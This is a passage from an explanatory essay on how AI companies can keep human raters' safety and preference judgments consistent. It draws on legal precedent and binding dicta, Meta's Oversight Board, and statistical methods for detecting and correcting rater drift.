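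Another weakness is that the software retrieves cases by the similarity of their wording. Chen and Zhang note that lawyers use specialized indexes, which record features such as the jurisdiction, and that most projects lack such an index and use similarity of meaning as a substitute. The software may treat questions about two painkillers as almost identical even if an overdose of one is far more dangerous, though the rater can reject a misleading precedent. A question about sleeping pills may raise the same issue as a painkiller question but not be among the 15 cases retrieved, and the rater cannot mark a precedent that the software missed.

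### How much of a decision should bind?

In the experiment, only the earlier verdicts were binding. A review panel that explains its decisions must also settle which parts of the explanation later panels have to follow. Lawyers call the binding part of a decision its holding and any other statement in it dictum. The usual test is whether the statement was necessary to reach the result. Suppose a March panel approves the answer with numbers for an adult and remarks that it would have referred a 15-year-old to a pharmacist. The remark is dictum because the panel did not need it to decide the adult's case. A September panel deciding a real 15-year-old's case could consider the remark but would be free to disagree.

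The Ninth Circuit has a broader test, and Tyler measured its effects in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*. In a 2001 case about a search for marijuana, four judges argued that a panel's ruling on an issue binds later panels, whether or not the result depended on it, if the panel resolved the issue after reasoned consideration in a published opinion. In 2005 a majority of an eleven-judge panel, the Ninth Circuit's usual form of full-court review, adopted this view in an extradition case. In 1986 the court had decided that a member of the Irish Republican Army failed the first part of a two-part test, and then explained the second part anyway. The 2005 majority treated that explanation as binding law. Under this rule, the March panel's remark about 15-year-olds would probably bind the September panel too, provided the user's age was a genuine issue in the March case.

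The judges who wanted the change hoped to stop colleagues from avoiding precedents they disliked. One told Tyler that colleagues used to read a holding broadly if they agreed with it and call it dictum if they did not. Liberal panels often seemed to dismiss conservative opinions this way, and vice versa.

To find out whether behavior changed, Tyler searched published Ninth Circuit opinions from 1993 to 2013 for terms such as "dicta". Of 1,512 results, 408 were cases in which the court had been asked to defer to one of its own earlier statements. Tyler and two law students each classified every case, and they initially disagreed on about 16%. After 2001, panels became 19 percentage points more likely to follow the earlier statement. The table gives approximate rates for a politically centrist panel, calculated from Tyler's regression results. The last row is the remainder after the other two.

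| What the later panel did | 1993–2001 | 2002–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the earlier statement | 31% | 50% |
| Distinguished it on the facts | 16% | 21% |
| Rejected it as dictum | 53% | 29% |

Panels rejected far fewer statements as dicta and mostly followed them instead. They may also have distinguished more of them. Tyler describes the increase in distinguishing as statistically significant, but the regression results in the article's appendix are compatible with no change.

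The rise does not seem to be part of a national trend. Tyler classified 589 cases from the Second and Fifth Circuits, which kept the usual test, and found no significant change in how often they followed their own statements. The subject of the cases and the politics of the judges did not explain the rise either. Still, the judges who adopted the rule were the same ones who applied it, so a growing respect for precedent could have produced both the rule and the change in behavior. The timing fits either explanation. Tyler expected a jump in 2005, but the rate had been climbing steadily since 2002, when only four judges supported the rule.

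### How a rule about precedent reached new judges

Tyler also interviewed 16 of the court's judges. Most, including some who thought the 2005 decision was wrong, accepted the broader test as the proper way to identify a holding. Nearly every judge who had declined to support the rule in 2001 or 2005 later wrote or joined an opinion that applied it.

The interviews also show some of the ways a norm passes to newcomers. One judge teaches the rule to new law clerks every year. Another learned it after joining the court, from a clerk who had previously worked for a different Ninth Circuit judge. Several explain it to visiting judges, who come from courts that use the usual test and sometimes propose to ignore a statement as dictum. Staff as well as judges have helped the court keep the rule as its membership has changed. An AI company that replaces its reviewers could benefit from keeping the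 staff who prepare cases for them.

The rule was less effective against judges who were determined to reach a particular result. One judge said it hadn't constrained them, because there was usually a way to distinguish the earlier case. Tyler's data support this to some extent, since the political relationship between the two panels helped predict whether the later panel would distinguish the earlier panel's statement. Making more of each decision binding stopped judges from dismissing those parts as non-binding, but they could still distinguish the earlier case, and they seem to do so most when they disagree with the decision.

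### The cost of deciding too much

A panel that settles a question before it has to will usually know less about it. The March panel was not deciding a 15-year-old's case, and nobody had argued for or against giving a teenager the numbers. Tyler adds that mistakes made this way are harder to correct under the broader rule. A party that won its case has little reason to appeal an unnecessary remark, and a later panel can no longer dismiss the remark as dictum.

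Tyler also worries that the rule gives more influence to judges with unusual views. The Ninth Circuit has 29 active judgeships. If six judges shared an unusual opinion, they would form the majority on about one in ten randomly drawn panels. The broader test would let each of these panels settle every issue its case raised, rather than only what the case required. Several judges told Tyler that this tempts colleagues to write more than they need to when they have the votes, and three named the late Judge Stephen Reinhardt as someone who took advantage of the rule. But one judge who had expected the problem had not seen much of it, and another reported writing more cautiously because of the rule.

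The Ninth Circuit's *Stein v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc* (2024) shows how long a careless statement can last. A federal law lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government, but bars a second person from bringing a related suit while the first is pending. In 2001 the court, without explanation, called this bar "jurisdictional", which means that a court has no power to hear the second suit. An eleven-judge panel repeated the label in 2015, again without analysis. In January 2024 a three-judge panel followed it despite newer Supreme Court decisions suggesting that the bar was not jurisdictional. Eleven judges then had to rehear the case to remove the label, 23 years after it first appeared. By then the Tenth Circuit had adopted the same view based only on the 2001 statement.

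In a concurring opinion, Judge Danielle Forrest, joined by Judge Patrick Bumatay, urged the court to abandon its rule that dicta can be binding. Forrest argued that judges may only decide the cases before them, and that binding dicta make an opinion resemble legislation. Every other federal court of appeals treats dicta as persuasive at most, and Forrest saw no sign that this had destabilized their law. Judge Lawrence VanDyke had similarly warned, in a dissent from the Ninth Circuit's *Ford v. Peery* (2021), that the rule was vague and open to abuse. The other nine judges in *Stein* did not join the concurrence, and the court does not appear to have repealed the rule since.

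Forrest also objected that the court had replaced one vague test with another. Its later decisions say that only "well-reasoned" dicta are binding, and judges can easily disagree about what is well reasoned. Tyler, however, found very little disagreement in the 408 cases over whether an earlier panel had actually decided an issue. Both can be true because it is easier to see that a panel ruled on an issue than to judge how well it reasoned. Stein suggests that panels sometimes check only whether an earlier panel ruled on the issue, and not whether it reasoned well.

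Tyler concludes that the broader rule suits large courts with many changing panels, mostly routine cases and an active system of full-court review. It is much less suited to small courts with difficult and important cases. Most AI rating resembles the large court, but with far more panels and an even higher share of routine cases. That favors making more of each decision binding, but only if somebody can correct a bad one quickly. A company could also have each panel list the issues it was asked to decide separately from any further advice, and bind later panels only to the rulings on those issues.

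### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board applies a weaker form of precedent to judgments much like those of AI raters. Since 2020 this outside body has reviewed the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Members serve at most three terms of three years each, and a small panel hears each case. All members can review the panel's draft before publication, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Review by the whole board is therefore routine, unlike full-court review in the courts of appeals.

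Under the board's charter, which Facebook published in 2019, panels should treat earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. A panel may therefore depart from a precedent, unlike a panel of a court of appeals. The charter also requires Meta to carry out the decision on the post and consider applying it to identical posts in similar circumstances, but the board's wider policy recommendations are only advice. A broad remark by one panel therefore has less power than it would in the Ninth Circuit.

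The board's decisions often cite earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that its panels follow them. In the Sixth Circuit, Lee found much higher compliance with precedent when counting favorable citations than when comparing outcomes. Comparing outcomes would be difficult for the board's decisions, because the board accepts only a tiny share of appeals and looks for difficult and significant ones, so closely matched cases are uncommon. Since its record on precedent is hard to assess, its early review of drafts is probably a better model for an AI company.

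### What a later rater needs to know

Most archives of ratings contain only a case and a choice, so a later rater has to guess the reason. Tyler describes a similar problem in courts that treat a holding as only the facts and the result. Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park, and a court overturns a conviction for riding a tricycle there because human-powered objects are not vehicles. If only the facts and the result are binding, a later court may still convict a cyclist if it can find another reason for the tricycle ruling, such as that a tricycle is a toy.

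Recording a past decision without its reasons leaves later raters free to decide as they like. If the archive records only that the March panel preferred the answer with numbers, a September rater can't tell whether that choice depended on the user's age, the drug, or the user having taken only one dose. Almost any new case differs from the old one in some way, so a rater who dislikes the precedent can almost always find a reason not to apply it. A conscientious rater may instead follow the precedent in a case where the March panel would have decided differently.

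Caputo compares precedent in law with training data in AI, since judges and models both extend patterns from past cases to new ones. Often the past cases are compatible with several patterns. A judge then chooses among them by considering values such as fairness, and gives reasons that inform later judges. A reward model trained on bare labels also has to settle on one pattern, but it receives no reasons with which to choose. (Caputo now collaborates with researchers at the University of Washington who developed case law grounding.)

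Chen and Zhang's results are the best reply to this objection. Their participants saw past decisions without reasons and still matched the earlier judgments better than people who had rules. A group of 15 similar cases can show roughly where a community draws the line, even if nobody has explained it. This should work best for familiar questions with many close precedents, and least well when a new case has a feature that none of the old ones had. Chen and Zhang left out reasons because writing an argument for every case takes a lot of work, and they see fuller reasoning by analogy as a way to improve the method.

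A company could therefore keep only the labels for routine items and write fuller records for disputed ones. The table outlines such a record for the March decision.

| What to record | Example | Why a later rater needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | The user's question and both answers | To compare it with the new case |
| The question put to the panel | "Which answer is better?", under the March guideline | To avoid applying the verdict to a different question or an outdated rule |
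| The votes and each member's reasons | Numbers preferred, two to one | To see how close the decision was and whether the majority agreed on why |
| The facts that mattered | An adult who had taken one dose and no alcohol | To distinguish the case of a user who has been drinking |
| Issues left open | Users under 18 | To know where the panel made no ruling |
| Precedents considered | Two followed, one distinguished because of the drug | To trace an error back to its source |
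| Current status | Binding, or overruled on a given date | To avoid following a decision that no longer applies |

Recording each member's reasons matters because a majority may agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it. In the earlier example of the three reviewers, Y and Z both found no violation, but for opposite reasons. A record that gave only Y's reason would present one person's view as the panel's.

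The record should also show who supported each part of the decision. According to Forrest, only four of the eleven judges joined the 2001 passage that began the Ninth Circuit's rule, but some later panels cited it as if the full court had adopted it. The 2005 majority then relied on those panels. Recording the vote on that passage might have prevented the mistake.

Reasons also have drawbacks. They take time to write, they can contain careless remarks, and a later rater can quote them selectively. A company could test whether they are worth the effort by giving one group of new raters the old labels and another group the same labels with reasons. Both groups and members of the original panel would then separately judge cases with an unfamiliar feature, such as a user who has been drinking. If the reasons help, the second group's verdicts should be closer to the original panel's than the first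 group's are.

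## How can a shift in judgments be detected, explained and corrected?

The company can also use an archive of past verdicts to check whether new raters judge as their predecessors did. It gives them a sample of old items without the old verdicts, then compares the two sets of judgments. Items that each new group judges again are called anchor items. Because the items stay the same, any difference must come from the raters, their instructions or chance.

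Suppose the old pool marked 60 of 200 chatbot answers as violations of a guideline, and the new pool marks 84.

| | New pool: violation | New pool: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pool: violation | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Old pool: no violation | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

### Telling a shift from noise

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no judgments, ignores the 144 items that kept their verdict. If the two pools have the same standards, the other 56 should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

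(40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) ≈ 10.3

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons and 10.3 in about one in 750, so the people who judged the anchors the second time were almost certainly stricter.

A set of 200 anchors will often miss a shift of less than about seven percentage points, because with 56 changed verdicts, changes in one direction must outnumber those in the other by at least 15 to pass the 5% threshold. If verdicts change at the same rate, a company would need about 2,700 anchors to have a 50% chance of detecting a two-point shift.

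A significant result doesn't prove that turnover changed the pool's standards, because the test allows for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of raters. If a single panel of three judged all the anchors in March, another March panel might have marked 80 violations instead of 60. The company needs a second panel from the old pool to learn how much its panels ordinarily differ.

How the company selects anchors can also create a false shift. Suppose one panel marked 100 of 1,000 items as violations, and a second panel from the same pool also marked 100, 70 of them the same items. The company wants plenty of violations among its anchors, so it takes all 100 that the first panel marked and 100 of the other 900. If the same pool judges these anchors again, it will clear about 30 of the first 100 and mark only about three of the others. McNemar's statistic is then about 22, which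 looks like strong evidence that raters have become more lenient, although nothing has changed. The difference arises because the anchors include every item the first panel marked by mistake but few of those it missed.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) demonstrated this problem in a large simulation for the testing organization ETS. Paired tests produced far too many false alarms when the anchors included equal numbers from each score level, but worked properly when the anchors had the same mix of scores as the original data. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) found that simple agreement rates can mislead in the same way, and that the problem also arises when an automated scorer does the second scoring. The problem therefore matters for companies that replace one model judge with another.

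Donoghue and Sgammato propose collecting second scores from the old raters while they are still available. The analyst groups items by their first score, compares the old raters' second scores with the new raters' scores within each group, and then combines the results. In the simulation, the method gave false alarms only about 2% of the time. It detected real changes in 75% to 79% of trials, averaged over changes of many sizes and samples of 50 to 1,000 items.

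Suppose a second panel from the old pool had judged the 200 anchors and reversed 20 verdicts in each direction.

| First old panel's verdict | Second old panel marks a violation | New pool marks a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation (60 items) | 40 (67%) | 44 (73%) |
| No violation (140 items) | 20 (14%) | 40 (29%) |

About 40 verdicts would have changed even without turnover, so most of the 56 changes are to be expected. But the new pool marks more violations in both rows, and twice as many in the second. Ordinary disagreement between these panels doesn't explain this increase.

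### How testing programs compare scorers across years

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, because different people may score the same essay question each year. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests students across the United States, uses trend scoring, in which current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment and the program compares the new scores with the original ones. It also has a second person score 5% of current answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones, to measure agreement among that year's scorers.

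NCES, the government agency that runs the assessment, compares agreement across years with agreement between scorers in the earlier year. The first should be within 8 percent of the second on questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 percent on questions with four to six. A larger gap prompts an investigation.

This rule could miss the shift in the example. The two old panels agreed on 80% of anchors and the old and new pools on 72%, a drop of eight points, which is just within the limit if the limit is in percentage points. Yet the share of violations rose by 12 points. NCES also sets a minimum of 0.7 for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Both pools would fail that test, the old with a kappa of 0.52 and the new with 0.40. These low values indicate that raters apply the guideline inconsistently, but not that the pool has become stricter. A company therefore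 needs to check the direction of changes as well as the amount of agreement.

Studies of long-running tests have found fairly modest drift. *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou) analyzed 104 raters who scored 59,899 people in a Finnish speaking test between 2009 and 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient with experience, and those who skipped rating sessions were more likely to become inconsistent. In the United States, Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

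That last result is reassuring for students, but less so for AI companies. A student's total combines many questions, so a change in how scorers judge one of them has a diluted effect. A model's behavior on teenagers' questions about painkillers may depend on a narrow group of labels, so a shift in those labels could have its full effect. The summary also comes from a company in the scoring business, which has an interest in showing that scores are stable.

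### Separating strict raters from weak answers

Trend scoring compares groups. To estimate the severity of each rater, testing programs often use the many-facet Rasch model. Suppose raters score the safety of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. In its simplest form, the model is

ln(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = θ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the safety of the answer, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up the scale from *k* − 1 to *k*. Safer answers receive higher scores, stricter raters give lower ones, and some steps up the scale are harder than others. If raters score several criteria, the formula also subtracts the difficulty of the criterion being scored.

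In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to 18 raters of a German writing exam. Despite extensive training, their severities ranged from −2.24 (most lenient) to 2.40 (most severe). If an average rater choosing between two neighboring levels for an essay were equally likely to pick either, the most lenient rater would pick the higher level about 90% of the time and the most severe rater about 8%.

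Raw averages can hide differences in how strictly raters score. Two raters' scores averaged 3.45 and 3.48 on a four-level scale, but the first rater had received stronger essays. After adjustment for this, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94.

The model can make this adjustment only if shared items connect the raters. Suppose March raters score only March answers, September raters score only September answers, and scores fall. The raters may have become stricter, or the answers may have become less safe. More data of this kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because raising α for every September rater and θ for every September answer by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Anchor items can distinguish them because both groups score the same answers.

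A few shared essays may be enough to connect separate groups of raters. Seventeen of the exam's raters formed three groups with no essays in common, so the eighteenth scored two essays from each of the other raters. This put all the raters on one scale, although two essays per rater is not much to base a precise comparison on.

Raters who remain from one cohort to the next also link the cohorts and can pass on norms. But using them to compare cohorts assumes that their own severity has not changed, and the Finnish results cast some doubt on that. Anchor items stay the same while raters gain experience, so a company should use both anchor items and continuing raters.

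Once analysts have estimated the change in severity, they can correct for it. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes how researchers rescored a state's first-year reading and writing tests and used the results to adjust the second year's scores. In the anchor example, the odds of a violation rose from 60:140 to 84:116, an increase of about 0.52 in the log odds. If half of the new raters consider an answer a violation, the company could subtract this increase to get a rough estimate that 37% of the old pool would have done so. This correction makes sense only if the company wants to keep the old standard.

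The correction also assumes that raters differ along a single scale, from lenient to strict. Suppose half of the 200 anchors concern medical advice and half concern insults, with 30 old violations in each half. All 40 new violations are medical, and all 16 cleared items are insults. The new pool is therefore much stricter about medical advice (70 violations instead of 30) and more lenient about insults (14 instead of 30). Measured by a single severity figure, it would appear moderately stricter overall. Correcting every label toward leniency would then move the judgments on insults even further from the old ones. Analysts can extend the Rasch model to let a rater's severity vary by topic, but they need enough anchors on each topic to estimate that severity.

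### Is it a new mix of views?

A correction can restore the old numbers even if the cause of the change remains unknown. The right response depends on whether the new pool contains a different mix of views, its members read the guideline differently, or people who were already in the pool changed their minds.

To test for a change in the mix, the company can weight the new raters' votes so that the new pool has the same mix of views as the old one. Survey researchers call this poststratification. Suppose earlier test items identified some raters as lenient and others as strict, and the groups vote on the anchors as follows.

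| Group | Share of old pool | Share of new pool | New raters' votes for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Strict | 30% | 70% | 51% |

Without weights, new raters vote for a violation 42% of the time (0.3 × 21% + 0.7 × 51%). Weighted to the old pool's shares, they do so 30% of the time (0.7 × 21% + 0.3 × 51%), the same as before turnover, so the change in mix would account for the whole shift. If the reweighted figure were 38%, the mix would account for only four of the 12 points, and the company would have to look for another cause for the other eight.

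The company must reweight individual votes rather than majority verdicts, because majority voting exaggerates differences between pools. It should also sort raters using items other than the anchors, because if it called raters "strict" for marking many anchors as violations, reweighting could make almost any shift disappear. Sorting them by demographic group is a poor substitute, because demographics predict little about a rater's judgments.

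Reweighting reduces precision. Each lenient rater's vote in this example counts 2.3 times and each strict rater's 0.43 times, so 100 new raters provide about as much information as 57 equally weighted ones. If the new pool contained no lenient raters, reweighting couldn't correct for their absence. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends collecting information about raters that would allow this kind of correction, but doesn't test how well it works.

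### Is it a different reading of the guideline?

Asking raters to explain every judgment is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each rater's labels to infer the rules they apply.

The software first records which concepts appear in each text, such as a weapon, a drug or a model changing the subject. It then searches for rules that use combinations of these concepts to predict when a rater will label a text unsafe. A rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". Texts that match no rule count as safe. Because the software uses the same concepts for everyone, an analyst can compare two raters' rules and list those that only one of them seems to follow.

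In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference. The method also predicted 71% to 91% of the labels from five ordinary language models and of the original labels in two datasets. However, accuracy can be high even when the rules miss many violations. The rules inferred for one model caught only 47% of the texts it had labeled unsafe.

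Oesterling and colleagues then studied 123 people who had each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The instructions asked only whether the chatbot's response was safe, but some raters misunderstood the task and consistently labeled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guideline was unclear about these cases, and the experts who set the reference labels had considered the responses safe.

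A company could use this method to compare its old and new pools on the anchor items. If only the new raters seem to follow the rule "unsafe if the answer gives a dose", the company can check whether the guideline supports that rule. But the accuracy figures don't come from individual human raters, so the company should treat an inferred rule as a hypothesis. It can test the rule by giving a clarified guideline to a randomly chosen half of the new raters. If their verdicts return to the old level and the other half's do not, the shift probably came from a different reading of the guideline.

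Even then, it can be hard to tell whether raters interpret a term differently or hold different values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. In one case, raters with college degrees considered a response that could pass for medical advice (tea for a cough) unsafe, while raters with at most a high school education considered it safe. The groups might read "medical advice" differently, or they might disagree about the risk. Clarifying the term would also mean choosing between their views.

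### Did the raters who stayed change their minds?

Turnover cannot explain a change in the verdicts of raters who stayed. If the company has each remaining rater's March verdicts on the anchors, it can ask them to judge the same items again in September. Suppose these raters voted for a violation 30% of the time in March and 31% in September, while newcomers vote for one 50% of the time. The shift then comes almost entirely from the newcomers. If the remaining raters had instead risen to 42%, something other than turnover would have affected everyone.

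Individual raters are unstable, so the company should look for a net shift in one direction and ignore how many verdicts were reversed. Raters may also remember their earlier verdicts, which would make them seem more stable than they are.

A net movement among these raters still doesn't prove that their values changed. They may have received new training, become used to the material, or adopted the newcomers' reading of the guideline. The company can rule out some of these explanations by giving the raters the exact March instructions and asking for their reasons on the items where their verdicts changed. Accurate records of when other changes took place also help. Neittaanmäki used the Finnish data to examine whether a new lead examiner, a change between on-site and remote training, or a different group of raters could explain changes in severity, an analysis that requires such records.

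### Fixing the mix with simulated raters

If the mix of raters is the problem, a company could also simulate the old mix. Gordon and colleagues introduced an early version of this idea, jury learning, in 2022. As Zhang and Çöltekin describe it, a model learns to predict each rater's label from the text, the rater's identity and their demographic attributes. The developer then chooses what proportion of a jury comes from each group, and the software draws simulated raters in those proportions and combines their predicted labels.

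A company could use this method to keep the jury at 70% lenient and 30% strict members after the real pool has changed, and could even include people who have left. The company also has to choose the jury's composition explicitly, whereas in ordinary majority voting the composition depends on who was recruited.

The result depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Zhang and Çöltekin's newer demographic model outperformed one with a separate predictor for each rater but no demographic information. Its F1 score was 0.725 versus 0.608 on hate speech, and 0.645 versus 0.543 on toxicity. The researchers attribute the weaker results to a shortage of data, since many raters had supplied 20 or fewer training labels.

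Even the better method made many mistakes. On hate speech, about 27% of the positive labels it predicted were wrong, and it missed about 27% of the positive labels that raters gave. On toxicity, it missed a third of the positive labels. Averaging over a jury would cancel some of these errors, but it would not correct a tendency to make a whole group seem more lenient than it is.

The model had already learned from most of these raters' earlier labels, as it would have for a jury of former raters. The remaining difficulty is that a simulated rater from March can't learn that a drug has since become more dangerous, or reconsider after hearing a good argument. The simulation is also least reliable on new kinds of questions, where the company would most like to know what its former raters would have said.

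### When anchors and retraining mislead

Raters may learn to recognize anchor items, especially if a vendor uses them to decide which raters to keep. They may then give the expected answers on the anchors while their other judgments drift. To prevent this, a company can hide the anchors among ordinary work and keep them out of training materials.

Anchors also become dated. A new safety warning can make last year's verdict on a painkiller wrong, and a guideline revision can make it irrelevant. Answers from an old model may no longer resemble the ones raters see now. The company therefore has to replace some anchors regularly and have the current pool judge the replacements before its members leave.

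If a project eventually replaces all of its anchors, it can compare distant pools of raters only through a chain of intermediate pools, and the errors accumulate. One comparison like the example has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and four such comparisons with independent errors have a combined margin of about 14 points. A small permanent set of anchors on questions whose facts rarely change would let the project compare distant pools directly.

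If a company finds a shift, retraining its raters to reproduce the old verdicts may not correct it. According to the Council of Europe guide, training can make each rater more consistent, but even rigorous training is unlikely to reduce differences in severity to an acceptable level. The guide recommends treating raters as independent experts, who may differ in severity as long as each applies a steady standard. Analysts can then correct for the differences.

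Raters who are penalized for disagreeing may copy their colleagues, and the Rasch model then treats the copied judgments as independent evidence, which can make the data look better than they are. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If retraining removed all the disagreement, most of what it removed would not be error.

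Suppose the new pool marks exactly 60 anchors as violations after retraining. The raters may now understand the guideline better, or they may have learned which verdicts their supervisor wants. The company can check by testing them on hidden anchors that were not used in the training. It should also keep their verdicts from before retraining, which may be its only record of what the new raters thought.

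## When should a new panel be free to change a norm?

Retraining new raters to reproduce old verdicts makes sense only if the old norm is worth keeping. Suppose a company recruited all its first raters in one country, where people are used to rude jokes about politicians. When users asked for a blunt joke about a head of government, 70% of these raters preferred an answer that told one, and a review panel made this the norm. Two years later the company recruits in many countries. Raters from the first country now make up 20% of the pool, and 70% of them still favor the joke, but only 30% of the others do. Overall support falls to 38% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%), and a new panel wants the model to decline such requests.

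### Reasons to keep the old norm

One reason to keep the norm is Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. If the panel changes the norm, two users who ask for the same joke a month apart will get different answers. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, objects that the maxim gives almost no guidance until someone specifies what makes cases alike. A joke about a leader whom newspapers mock every day may not be like a joke about a leader whose critics go to prison. The first panel treated them as alike, perhaps because none of its members had lived under a government that imprisons its critics.

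People also rely on settled answers. A developer who built a satire app on the model would have to redesign it if the model started refusing the app's requests. But a user who wanted a single joke would lose little, so reliance is a weaker reason to keep the norm here than it would be if a clinic had based its patient leaflets on the model's answers about doses.

A third reason is that outcomes should not depend on who happens to be on the panel. *"Stare Decisis" and the Separation of Power*, an essay from the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, argues that deference to precedent reduces each judge's individual impact on the law. In the joke example, this argument supports keeping the norm because doing so limits the new raters' individual impact. But it also supports changing the norm, which exists only because the company happened to recruit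 its first raters in one country, and keeping it would make their influence permanent.

Waldron (2012), in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, makes a more careful, layered argument. The first judge to face a question should work out what existing law implies and decide the case under a general rule, not as a one-off. A later judge who ignored that rule would turn the first decision into a one-off, so later judges should treat the rule as belonging to the whole court. Finally, people need law that is fairly constant, so judges should not overturn such rules lightly. Waldron starts from Schauer's 1987 remark that "Today is not only yesterday's tomorrow; it is also tomorrow's yesterday." A judge who expects successors to follow a ruling has a reason to make it one they can follow.

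This argument applies to a review panel that wrote down a norm about political jokes. It gives little support to individual raters' choices, because they click on an answer without adopting any rule.

Ronald Dworkin, who compared judging to writing a chain novel, based his case for consistency on what he called integrity, by which he meant that a government should act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are best. His example of a failure is a "checkerboard" law that allows abortion only for women born in odd-numbered years. Each side gets half of what it wants, but no principle justifies treating the two groups of women differently. A model that mocked presidents but not prime ministers would have the same fault.

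Integrity does not always favor the older decision. Dworkin accepted that a court may abandon a narrow line of cases to stay faithful to more fundamental principles. If the rest of the company's guideline strongly protects political criticism, integrity favors keeping the jokes, but if the guideline elsewhere prohibits ridicule of named people, the joke norm may be an exception that the panel has to drop.

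### Reasons to change it

Peters points out in *Foolish Consistency* (1996) that if later courts follow a mistaken decision, one mistake becomes two, then three, and eventually a line of cases. The same would happen in an archive of ratings. If 50 later panels apply the joke norm, the archive will contain 51 decisions supporting that norm, all based on the first panel's judgment.

Peters distinguishes between valuing consistency for its effects and valuing it for its own sake, and rejects the second. Suppose the model wrongly insulted one politician last year. Insulting another this year would treat the two alike, but it would do nothing for the first and would wrong the second. Peters argues that unequal treatment troubles people because one of the parties is treated unjustly, which is a reason to decide the next case correctly. Peters similarly argues against Dworkin that integrity is not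 a value separate from justice and so cannot justify an unjust decision. Following precedent can still be justified where predictability itself helps people, as it helps the developer of the satire app.

Rigid precedent can also encourage evasion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did not accept that it could overrule its own decisions until 1966. Peters quotes the legal scholar Max Radin, who wrote that lawyers and judges in that earlier period had carried the practice of distinguishing precedents to "a very high pitch of ingenuity". A review panel that cannot change the joke norm may likewise start claiming that every new joke differs from those the norm covers.

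Kozel (2012), in *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent*, accepts much of Waldron's argument but adds that following precedent has drawbacks. Someone with a good argument for change has to overcome a presumption that they will lose. A court that follows a flawed precedent also departs from its best reading of the constitution or statute, even though these texts are a source of general rules too. A panel at an AI company would do something equivalent if it followed an old ruling over the plain words of the guideline.

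In 1992 the Supreme Court reaffirmed the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion, although some of the justices in the majority had reservations about it. Peters considers the justices' open weighing of consequences the only defensible way to use precedent, whatever one thinks of the result. Kozel replies that the Court never explained why the benefits to the rule of law outweighed the harm of keeping a possible error. Caputo notes that when the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, the dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law.

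Kozel doubts that judges can make this calculation case by case, and would instead have a court decide in general how strong the presumption in favor of precedent should be. Kozel recommends a presumption that is "meaningful but measured".

A simple calculation helps explain why a new panel should presume in favor of the existing norm. Suppose a norm is either right or wrong, and each of two panels independently has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. When they disagree, the new panel is right only half the time, so changing the norm brings no expected gain in accuracy and upsets anyone who relied on the old one. If the new panel has an 80% chance instead, it is right in about 63% of disagreements (only the new panel is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and only the old panel in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%). The new panel therefore needs some reason, beyond the disagreement itself, to think it is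 better placed than the old one.

The new panel in the example has such a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, one possible reason to trust appellate decisions is that judges on large benches pool their experience. A panel from many countries can similarly draw on experience the first panel lacked, such as knowing where a joke about the president could get a user arrested. It has no such advantage in judging how people in the first panel's country will take a joke about their own prime minister.

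Sometimes the first panel was right, but circumstances have since changed. After a political assassination, people may hear a joke about a politician's death as a threat. If a new panel revises the norm for this reason, the old labels that favored the joke were still correct when raters gave them.

### Has anyone really changed their mind?

The calculation assumes that the new verdict is a considered judgment, but a changed answer may reflect fatigue or chance. Keswani and colleagues, who ran the kidney study, ask whether an AI model should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither when an answer changes. They argue that the remedy depends on the cause. A developer could give recent answers more weight if people have reconsidered, but should use training methods that tolerate noise if the changes are random. Someone whose view is still forming may need more cases to think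 about before the developer relies on any answer.

A company could apply four tests before it accepts a change in a norm.

Others can check a stated reason like "This joke could get the user arrested", but not one like "I didn't like it". But Keswani and colleagues document differences between what participants said mattered to them and what their choices implied.

**Persistence.** The company can ask the question again on another day, when raters are rested. With 100 raters, 38% support has a margin of error of about ten points, so a repeat of that result would be good evidence that most of the pool rejects the joke. It would rule out fatigue or a passing mood as the cause, but not a lasting prejudice. Taking longer to answer doesn't show that a view is settled either, since participants in the kidney study who did so were slightly less consistent.

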